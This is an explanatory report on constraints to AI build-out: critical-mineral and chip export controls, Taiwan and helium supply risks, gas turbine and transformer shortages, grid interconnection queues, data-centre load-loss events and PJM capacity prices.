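China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023. In December 2024, after Washington widened its chip controls, China banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its reviews of graphite exports. It imposed controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, and broadened them that October, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

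The December 2024 ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies rerouted shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Rerouting works as long as other countries can still buy. A ban on all exports would be much harder to get around, but China would also lose all its foreign customers.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in late October 2025, and China suspended the ban the following month. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The pause on its additional rare-earth controls ends earlier, on 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

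China has given up little of its control. Exporters still need licences, and the ban on sales to American military users or for military purposes still applies, according to the Commerce Ministry notice reported in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In return for the rare-earth pause, Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would extend trade restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. That suspension also ends on 10 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

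### American chip controls

The United States controls other parts of the supply chain. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. It revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on computing items and chipmaking equipment and cut Chinese buyers off from high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

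Since then Washington has loosened some controls and tightened others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, and began to judge applications case by case. For each product, shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company ships to American customers. The exporter also has to certify that the sales won't take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.

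Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use AI chips that it couldn't buy by renting them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

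A rule BIS released on 16 November is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The five leading developers averaged more than a million H100-equivalents each in late 2025, so the limit is low enough to cover almost any large AI project. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

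The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. China's Commerce Ministry said the new restrictions broke understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures.

### Network hubs as weapons

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the best-known theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks of money, data and goods tend to run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can shut its rivals out (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

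The November rule could do both. It denies computing power to Chinese companies, and exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American officials could learn a lot from those records about who uses AI chips abroad. China's mineral controls fit the chokepoint half of the theory. The Straits Times reports that they helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

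The main objection to the theory is that cutting off supply speeds up substitution. Customers who have lost a supply once have a reason to pay for another source, so a country weakens its position by cutting them off. Some evidence supports this. Since China's controls began, companies have announced gallium recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States, and according to Akimitsu none of them needs a new mine.

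But the new supply is slow to arrive. China still made about 99% of primary gallium in 2025, two years after licensing began. Buyers are also slow to change materials. Manufacturers long expected to replace copper with aluminium once copper cost three times as much. Akimitsu reports that copper has cost more than three and a half times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, but they haven't switched. More often, manufacturers keep the same material and use less of it. Rare-earth use per unit is nearly 30% below its 2010 level.

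China may also keep more leverage by suspending a ban than by enforcing it. When Chinese gallium returns to the market, a new recovery plant elsewhere may lose its customers, and China can restore the ban long before anyone builds another plant. The objection therefore seems right about the next decade and mostly wrong about the next year or two, unless governments pay for alternatives even while China is exporting.

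### War or blockade in Taiwan

Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced logic chips used for AI, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Bloomberg Economics (2026) uses 62% for the most advanced logic chips in general, based on factory capacity in 2024. Akimitsu's figure is 92%, but it is based on a 2021 report. The estimates probably differ mainly in which chips they count. The higher figures are the better guide for accelerators.

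TSMC's plants in Arizona could replace little of this today. The consultant Handel Jones estimates that they process 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers in Taiwan, according to a New York Times report summarised by UDN. The Arizona plants' most advanced process is 4 nanometres, while TSMC makes Nvidia's new Rubin chips in Taiwan on a 3-nanometre process.

TSMC also flies every chip it makes in Arizona back to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade could leave finished American wafers unpackaged. Other companies might package some of them, but they have far less capacity than TSMC. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona isn't due to start mass production until 2028, according to MForum.ru.

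This will improve slowly. TSMC aims to begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027. The company broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but has given no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Taiwanese law requires overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those at home. The economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced processes to be in the United States by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026).

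Bloomberg has the most detailed public estimate of what a crisis would cost. It estimates that in the first year, a war between the United States and China would cost $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, and a blockade would cost 5.3%. The war would reduce American GDP by 6.6% and China's by 11%. Bloomberg considers both events unlikely for now.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions:

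- Both crises last a year, although Bloomberg thinks a blockade would end much sooner.
- Output in industries that use chips falls in line with chip supply. In a blockade, that means 60% less production of advanced electronics and 30% less of cars and home electronics.
- In a war, trade between the United States and China stops completely, and China withholds its own older-generation chips.
- In a war, financial markets suffer a shock similar to the one after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In a blockade, the shock is less than half as large. A collapse in AI shares could be worse.

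Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would reduce world output by 5.3%. Industries that use chips directly also produce about 5.3% of world output, by coincidence. As a rough check, if their output fell by 30–60%, the direct loss would be 1.6–3.2% of world output. The rest of Bloomberg's estimate comes from industries that buy from or sell to them, from tariffs and from financial markets. The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its site Vision of Humanity, puts the first-year loss from a blockade lower, at 2.8%. Its estimate for a war, $10 trillion, is much closer to Bloomberg's.

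The chip industry's estimate for the United States is worse than Bloomberg's. A confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, revealed in Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11% and China's by 16%. It also found that many large technology companies had enough chips for several months, whereas Bloomberg expects stocks to run out within weeks. That difference matters a lot if a blockade is short.

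Buyers can't easily switch to other chips either. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that a company changing its source of chips has to alter its software and get new certification, which can take a long time.

### How the loss of one supplier spreads

Taiwan is also at risk of an earthquake, which Bloomberg's scenarios don't cover. An earthquake would leave international trade and most shipping intact, so the total loss would probably be smaller than in a year-long blockade. But the damage to chipmaking could last longer. Undamaged fabs could restart within months of a blockade ending, while a fab with wrecked lithography machines would need new ones from ASML, which already can't meet demand.

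Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat (2016) found in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* that when a natural disaster struck a supplier of listed American companies, those companies' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. That is a large effect, since a single supplier usually provides only a small part of what a company buys. The losses were concentrated among customers that depended on inputs they couldn't easily get from another supplier. Chips designed for one TSMC process are an example of such an input.

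In *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), Vasco Carvalho and colleagues traced the effects of the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Companies outside the disaster area lost sales when their suppliers or customers were inside it, and so did companies with only indirect links to the area. The disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year.

Bloomberg's estimate of the loss from a blockade of Taiwan is about eleven times the Japanese figure, and it applies to the whole world. The Japanese figure measures an actual event, while Bloomberg's comes from a model that assumes manufacturers can't work around the missing chips at all. But few companies in the Japanese disaster area had a share of a world market close to TSMC's. The disaster studies support Bloomberg's view that losses spread well beyond the companies that use chips directly, but they can't confirm its totals.

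### Helium and gas from the Middle East

In 2026, war threatened chipmakers' supply of helium, a cheap but vital input. Iranian strikes hit Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex, and QatarEnergy stopped all production there at the start of March. The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most Western shipping. Qatar had produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

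Helium is a by-product of natural gas, so Qatar's helium exports stopped when its exports of liquefied gas did. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals onto the wafer, and they have no good substitute for most of these uses. Taiwan was especially exposed. Its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Taiwan also depends on imported energy, so a long loss of Gulf gas could threaten the electricity supply to its fabs.

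Spot prices of helium more than doubled. As the cost-share formula suggests, the price mattered less to chipmakers than whether they could get helium at all. The American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect no more than half its normal monthly supply, according to *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* (Hindustan Times). The closed strait also trapped about 200 of the special containers that carry helium, and moving them back into position could take months, according to *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026).

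Most of the initial loss came from the shutdown and the closed strait. Repairs might take up to five years, but the damage itself cuts Qatar's yearly exports by only 14%, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 9 million cubic metres a year, or less than 5% of world production, whereas a third of world production was lost in March.

The chip industry seems to have avoided a general stoppage. The quantity of DRAM sold in the third quarter of 2026 was about 4% higher than a year earlier, although it might have grown more if helium had been plentiful. Chipmakers can outbid almost any other user because helium is a small part of their costs. Hospitals need it for MRI scanners and are less able to pay higher prices, so this could become another case of crowding out.

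Governments and buyers reacted in ways that shifted the supply risk without removing it. On 10 July, China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply, which threatened to tighten the market further (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). Asian buyers turned from Qatar to the United States (Yu, 2026, *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*). American helium doesn't have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, but relying on it makes Asian chipmakers more dependent on a government that already restricts chip exports.

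## Getting electricity to data centres: equipment and grid connection

Accelerators can't run until their site has enough electricity. The record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The flagship site of Stargate, a project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, is in Abilene, Texas. It will draw up to 1.2 gigawatts, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

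People use "power shortage" for three different problems:

- Too little generation: power plants can't produce enough electricity when demand is highest.
- Too little equipment: a project has land and money but is waiting for turbines, for transformers (which raise or lower voltage) or for switchgear (the breakers and switches that isolate circuits).
- Slow permission: the grid operator hasn't yet decided whether and how the project can connect.

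Some regions don't have enough generating capacity. In 2025 PJM, the largest American grid operator, couldn't buy enough future capacity to meet the demand it projected. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts a shortfall for the summer of 2028. Such shortfalls occur when demand peaks. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity was unused half the time, so data centres that could cut their use at peaks would need far fewer new plants.

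Developers have planned so many power plants that every American grid has more generating capacity waiting to connect than its peak demand. Many of those plants will never be built, but slow approvals and scarce equipment are part of the reason generation is short.

### How a project gets permission to connect

A new power plant changes the flow of electricity through lines and transformers far away from it, so the grid operator has to study each one before it connects. Works in Progress describes a process that is roughly the same on every major American grid:

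1. The developer files a request and joins the interconnection queue, usually in order of arrival.
2. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new project added. If some part of the grid would overload, the operator works out which upgrades would prevent it and what they would cost. Engineers call this the system impact study.
3. The developer looks at the bill and decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.
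4. The operator designs the physical connection and quotes a cost for that too.
5. If the developer accepts, it signs an interconnection agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades. On most grids the plant has to wait until they are ready.

The median wait for a power plant to be connected rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. The difference suggests that about 21 months of the wait come after the agreement, although the two medians cover different groups of projects. Faster connection studies before the agreement would therefore remove only part of the wait.

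Withdrawals lengthen the wait for everyone else in the queue. Suppose a power line has room for 400 megawatts. Project A needs 300, which leaves 100. Project B also needs 300, so the operator tells it to pay for a $60 million upgrade that adds 500 megawatts of room. Project C needs 200, which fits on the upgraded line. Then B withdraws because of the bill. Without the upgrade, the line has room for only 100 megawatts, so the operator has to study C again, and C now faces the $60 million bill. C may withdraw as well, which could force another restudy further down the queue. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242-megawatt wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running.

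Developers withdrew 72% of the grid connection requests they had submitted since 2000. Joining the queue costs little, and developers don't learn the price of a connection until the grid operator has studied the project, so they file requests for projects that have no customers yet, or for the same project in several places. Longer waits give them more reason to do so. Operators now demand higher deposits and study projects in groups, but the backlog has kept growing.

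These medians are for power plants, but data centres go through a separate, similar queue. In October 2025 ERCOT had connection requests from data centres totalling 143.5 gigawatts, 1.7 times the highest demand it had ever served. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, puts the time to get a grid connection at 36 to 84 months, compared with 12 to 24 months to build a data centre.

### Gas turbines

Because of that gap, many developers plan to generate their own electricity behind the meter. Rabobank counts more than 130 gigawatts of such projects in the United States, over 80% of them gas. Most large gas plants are combined-cycle plants, in which a gas turbine drives one generator and its waste heat makes steam for a second turbine.

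Three companies dominate the gas turbine market. Of the 38 gigawatts of turbines that customers ordered worldwide from April to June 2026, Siemens Energy won 12.5, GE Vernova 11.3 and Mitsubishi Power 5.3, according to JPMorgan figures in the German news report *Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (Schick, 2026). Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 2,160, which makes the market highly concentrated by American standards, but far less so than lithography or packaging.

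Gas turbine orders now exceed what factories can make. Customers ordered about 100 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, up from 58 in 2024, while Schick puts world manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. In the first half of 2026 they ordered about another 67 gigawatts, roughly a full year's output.

Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimates that the average wait for a gas turbine rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. BloombergNEF, a research firm, has a similar figure for combined-cycle plants: five years in 2025, up from three and a half in 2023.

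Customers are ordering from GE Vernova years ahead. At the end of the third quarter of 2026, the company had 122 gigawatts of firm orders and reservations, according to Boursorama's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street*. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects at least 150 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would effectively sell out the company through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. That fits its plan to reach 30 gigawatts of yearly capacity by 2030, since 150 gigawatts is five years of output at that rate. However, up to 60 of the 150 gigawatts would be mostly reservations, which are less firm than orders.

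Buyers used to be able to avoid the wait for large turbines by ordering smaller ones. In March 2026 Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, put the delivery time for smaller turbines at 18 to 36 months. By September the chairman of Kawasaki Heavy Industries was saying that orders for its small and mid-sized turbines stretched about five years ahead, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei report. This is only one manufacturer's backlog, but it suggests that buyers who gave up on large turbines are ordering smaller ones and lengthening the wait for those too.

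In February 2026, Wood Mackenzie expected turbine waits to start falling by 2027 as new factories open. Mitsubishi Heavy plans to double its capacity for large turbines between the 2024 and 2030 financial years. But a quick improvement looks doubtful, because new factories shorten the wait only once yearly output exceeds yearly orders. Orders are still running ahead of output, and GE Vernova is already selling slots for 2032. The factories also need cobalt, yttrium, rhenium and tungsten carbide for heat-resistant alloys and coatings, and China dominates the supply of some of these.

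### Large transformers

A power plant needs a generator step-up transformer to raise its output to the voltage of long-distance lines, and substations need other large transformers to lower the voltage again. Manufacturers build most of these transformers to order, and the special electrical steel used in their cores is scarce.

The average wait for a transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. In the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for step-up transformers, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. In September 2025, Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* reported signs of improvement but still put waits at two to three years.

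In 2026, PwC analysts gave a longer wait of up to four years for high-capacity transformers, according to a Reuters Events report summarised in pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). This is a maximum for the largest units, so it doesn't show that the average wait has grown since 2025.

Demand for step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that the supply of power transformers falls 30% short of demand and that their prices have risen 77% since 2019. A price rise that large is hard to explain by bad purchasing alone. Some brokers told POWER that there is no real shortage and that utilities buy from too few places, but brokers earn money by finding transformers elsewhere. Purchasing habits probably still make the shortage look worse. Some developers now pay extra for factory slots before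 choosing a site, much as chip buyers placed duplicate orders after the pandemic.

New factories will take a while to help. Hitachi Energy is investing over $1 billion in American production, including a plant it plans to open in 2028.

### The Johns Hopkins forecast

In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) of Johns Hopkins University estimated how large the equipment shortage could become. They projected how much equipment the United States will need each year until 2030, for new projects and to replace old units. They then calculated how much copper, steel and other materials this equipment would require and compared that with the amounts likely to reach equipment makers.

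In the model, copper runs short first, in 2027. By 2030 the country lacks 16% of the equipment it needs if electricity demand grows moderately, and 28.5% if demand grows fast. In the fast-growth case, the shortfall in grid transformers is 14.5%. In the moderate case, there are enough grid transformers, but the country lacks other equipment, including 40% of the transformers that data centres need on their own sites.

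The order in which shortages appear depends on the model's rule that, when materials run short, grid transformers get priority and data-centre equipment comes last. Real manufacturers sell to whoever pays. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin says that utilities have to outbid data-centre developers who can pay extra for speed. The model therefore probably understates the shortage for utilities and overstates it for data centres.

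Yao and Dvorkin based their forecast on material supplies because manufacturers keep their factory capacity secret. They also assumed that equipment makers would get about the same share of each material as in past years, although a transformer maker short of copper could outbid other users. The fast-growth shortfall is 37% with the lowest shares from 2012 to 2021 and 21% with the highest. The forecast is a rough guide to how large the shortfall could be, and the current waits are better evidence of a shortage.

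### RAND's study of 220 components

*Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), by the think tank RAND, examines what would happen if these supply chains were disrupted further. It covers equipment for grid-connected power, on-site systems and bridge power, which is temporary on-site generation used until the grid connection is ready.

RAND listed 220 components. Of these, 113 belong to the grid (61 for generation and 52 for transmission) and 107 to on-site systems, including 44 for backup power. It gave critical components a vulnerability score that combines several measures, including supplier concentration, the number of importers, trade volatility and signs of falling imports.

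Generation equipment generally scored as more vulnerable than transmission equipment. The most vulnerable components included steam turbines, gas turbines and solar panel parts for generation, and large power transformers, conductors and circuit breakers for transmission. The higher scores for generation fit the order books, where turbines have longer waits than most transformers.

The scores depend on trade data, which can mislead. Imports may fall because foreign supply is shrinking or because American factories have replaced it. Customs categories are also broad, so RAND had to use the category for drilling and production platforms for geothermal wells.

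RAND then modelled several disruptions and compared the results with a base case with no additional delays. Disruptions to key components for grid-connected generation reduced available net capacity in 2030 by 7% to 31%, depending on the scenario and assumptions. Disruptions to battery components reduced the effective capacity of on-site systems by about 8%. The scenarios are illustrative, so the range does not measure how likely such losses are.

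The 8% figure covers only battery parts, so it doesn't show that on-site power is safe from equipment shortages. RAND found that bridge power and some on-site systems need many of the same components as grid projects, especially for generation. A developer who leaves the grid may avoid the interconnection queue but still have to wait for the same turbines.

### The argument that power binds less than people think

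CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. An Epoch AI article published in December 2025, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* by Anson Ho and colleagues, took the opposite view. In July 2026 Ostrovsky restated its central argument that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for power too, even from an expensive source.

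Rabobank's prices make it possible to check this for a one-gigawatt data centre running at full load all year:

electricity used: 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million MWh
from the grid, at $90–95 per MWh: about $0.8 billion a year
from on-site plants, at $100–165 per MWh: $0.9–1.4 billion a year

The Abilene site will cost well over $40 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is about $6.7 billion a year per gigawatt. Grid electricity then makes up 11% of the total yearly cost, close to Rabobank's estimate of 10–15%. The most expensive on-site power would cost about $0.66 billion a year more per gigawatt than the cheapest grid power, raising the total by 9%.

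Delay costs far more. If the finished site stood idle for a year, the owner would waste $6.7 billion of hardware and buildings. Five years of the most expensive on-site power would cost an extra $3.3 billion, so on-site power pays for itself if it gets the site running six months earlier. The calculation leaves out staff and repairs and treats buildings as wearing out as fast as chips, but neither changes the result much.

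xAI acted on this logic in Memphis. Its data centre could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines.

### Whether the argument survives the waits of 2026

A higher price can affect which buyer gets a gas turbine, but it can't raise output beyond what factories have time to build. How serious this is depends on how much of the supply data centres need. Goldman Sachs expects data centres' power demand in the United States to grow from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 gigawatts in 2027, according to ITHome, an average increase of 17.5 gigawatts a year. If gas turbines supplied all of that growth, these data centres would need a little over a quarter of the world's turbine output.

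AI companies could therefore get many turbines by outbidding other buyers, as they did with logic wafers. But most slots for the next few years are already taken, so a latecomer has to buy one from its holder or use an alternative. Rabobank lists fuel cells as the fastest option, at 90 days, though that speed would be hard to maintain if everyone ordered them. Kawasaki's order book suggests that suppliers of alternatives can book up quickly.

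The evidence so far mostly supports Epoch AI for the richest companies. The largest data centres have kept growing fast, and by 2026 chips had replaced power as the tightest constraint on the build-out. But NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation, and attributes this to power equipment. Developers also drop projects for lack of money, customers or permits, so equipment may explain only some of the delays and cancellations.

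The argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. If chip production catches up before turbine and transformer production does, power could become the bottleneck again around the end of the decade. Paying more would then mostly move the shortage to other buyers. Utilities would wait longer for transformers, and finished solar and wind farms could become stranded investments because they lack a transformer to connect them.

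China has much less trouble with electricity. It connected 429 gigawatts of new capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to Delaware Valley Journal. Most of this was wind and solar, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than gas or coal, but China's 54 gigawatts of new coal and gas plants alone exceeded all American additions. Rui Ma, an analyst who toured China's AI hubs in 2025, said people there treat energy for AI as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). However, American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy to use that power.

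## Grid reliability, household bills and local opposition

Even a connected data centre can cause problems for other grid users. Expected demand from data centres raises what other customers pay for generating capacity. If many data centres disconnect at once, the grid suddenly has too much power. Local opposition or a refused permit can also stop a data centre that has land, money and equipment.

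### How a voltage dip makes data centres disconnect

When a power line breaks or short-circuits, voltage drops across the surrounding area until circuit breakers isolate the fault, usually within a tenth of a second. Even a dip that short can crash a computer, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which take over instantly.

On 10 July 2024 these systems took about 1,500 megawatts of data centres in Virginia off the grid at nearly the same time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid, investigated. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes this sequence:

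1. A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, and breakers cut off the line within 42 milliseconds.
2. The breakers automatically switched the line back on, since many faults clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip. There were six dips in 82 seconds.
3. At each dip, UPS systems moved computers onto backup power. Battery systems usually return to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some data centres use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff typically have to reconnect those by hand.
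4. Some data centres also count the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay there until staff reconnect them.

When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and stayed off for hours. The utility's equipment worked as designed and disconnected none of it.

Each data centre's owner had a good reason to disconnect from the grid, because they wanted to protect the computers and had backup power ready. The஀trouble was that dozens of neighbouring sites used similar settings, so they disconnected together.

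### Why frequency and voltage rise

North American generators turn in step to produce alternating current at 60 hertz. When a large load disappears, the turbines still receive the same steam or gas but meet less resistance. They speed up and the frequency rises until their controls cut the output.

Heavy power flows lower the voltage along a line, so operators switch on equipment called capacitor banks to raise it. If the flow suddenly drops, the capacitors push the voltage too high. In the 2024 event, voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators had to switch capacitors off. Frequency reached 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle.

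Neither figure was dangerous, but a larger loss of demand could make power plants disconnect to protect themselves, which can lead to blackouts. Plants already running at their minimum output can't reduce it further, according to an article in POWER Magazine. The same loss is therefore probably more dangerous on a mild night than on a hot afternoon, because other demand falls at night while data centres keep running.

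### Larger losses in Virginia

Virginia had another such event in February 2025. PJM, the grid operator there, puts the loss at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. PJM executive Mike Bryson later asked what would happen if the grid lost 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that alchristie reposted in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*.

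On 22 July 2026 the grid operator PJM lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand. A conductor had pulled loose from a line in Northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a joint overheat. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, and another 1,099 megawatts followed about a minute later, according to preliminary findings from the utility Dominion (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Demand in Dominion's area fell by 22%.

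PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage that the first caused. This is the most worrying part of the event, because a loss that triggers further losses could grow into a much larger failure. But another voltage dip may also have contributed, because in Dominion's timeline the last attempts to switch the line back on came 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave.

The grid coped well. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. But the two main data-centre clusters in Northern Virginia have a combined maximum load of about 6,400 megawatts, so a larger loss is possible even if no more data centres open.

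The evidence that AI in particular causes these events is weak. The Virginia data centres also handle a lot of ordinary internet traffic, and the investigations don't separate the two. Texas has had many similar events since 2023, but all except four involved only cryptocurrency mines, according to conference slides published by NERC (2026). Of those four, three involved single industrial sites and one involved a mix of oil, gas and cryptocurrency sites. Still, the backup systems respond to voltage whatever the computers are doing, so new AI data centres with the same settings would add to the risk.

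### NERC's alerts and the new rules

NERC asked grid companies in September 2025 how they were preparing for large loads, and found that most lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it issued its highest-level alert. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions", including collecting each data centre's protection settings, simulating sudden losses, testing new sites before they open and installing fault recorders. Grid companies had to report their progress but face no penalty for ignoring the actions.

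NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the alert was issued because load losses and power swings can happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then made NERC's voluntary timetable compulsory. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the July event, ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by the end of the year and a plan for further ones by March 2027. Data centres themselves could be directly accountable under the reliability rules for the first time, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

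NERC's first standards won't require data centres to stay connected during a dip (known as ride-through), but NERC expects to add ride-through requirements in 2027. The drafts listed by NERC (2026) cover grid connection, data for simulations, communications and the coordination of protective equipment.

The size limit may also leave a gap. In May NERC was considering rules for sites of 20 megawatts or more. By October the proposal covered only sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). About 70 data centres dropped out in July 2024, with an average loss of about 21 megawatts each, and 40 in February 2025, with an average of roughly 38 to 45 megawatts. Some of these data centres would count together as one larger site, but others could escape the rules.

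Regional rules are further along. PJM has proposed requiring data centres to return to more than 90% of their previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering (Egan and Choi, 2026, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*). Texas has approved a similar rule but exempts data centres that were operating or had signed a connection agreement before mid-November 2025.

Dominion requires new data centres to ride through at least six attempts to switch a line back on, which matches the pattern seen in 2024. The utility AEP requires data centres to ride through only two consecutive disturbances, so one that disconnects on the third dip could still comply. Changing a dip counter may need only new settings, so this could be one of the cheaper problems in the chain to fix. Older equipment that can't tolerate dips would cost more to replace.

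### How expected demand gets into bills

PJM serves about 67 million people in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. It holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted plant receives the same price, the clearing price. Electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

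PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results. The reserve is the capacity bought beyond forecast peak demand.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Reserve | Target reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
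| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The total for the latest auction is the capacity bought times the price times the days in a year:

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 ≈ $16.4 billion

Because all plants get the same price, a small shortage raises the cost of all capacity. PJM bought 8% less capacity for 2025/26 than for the year before and paid almost seven times as much.

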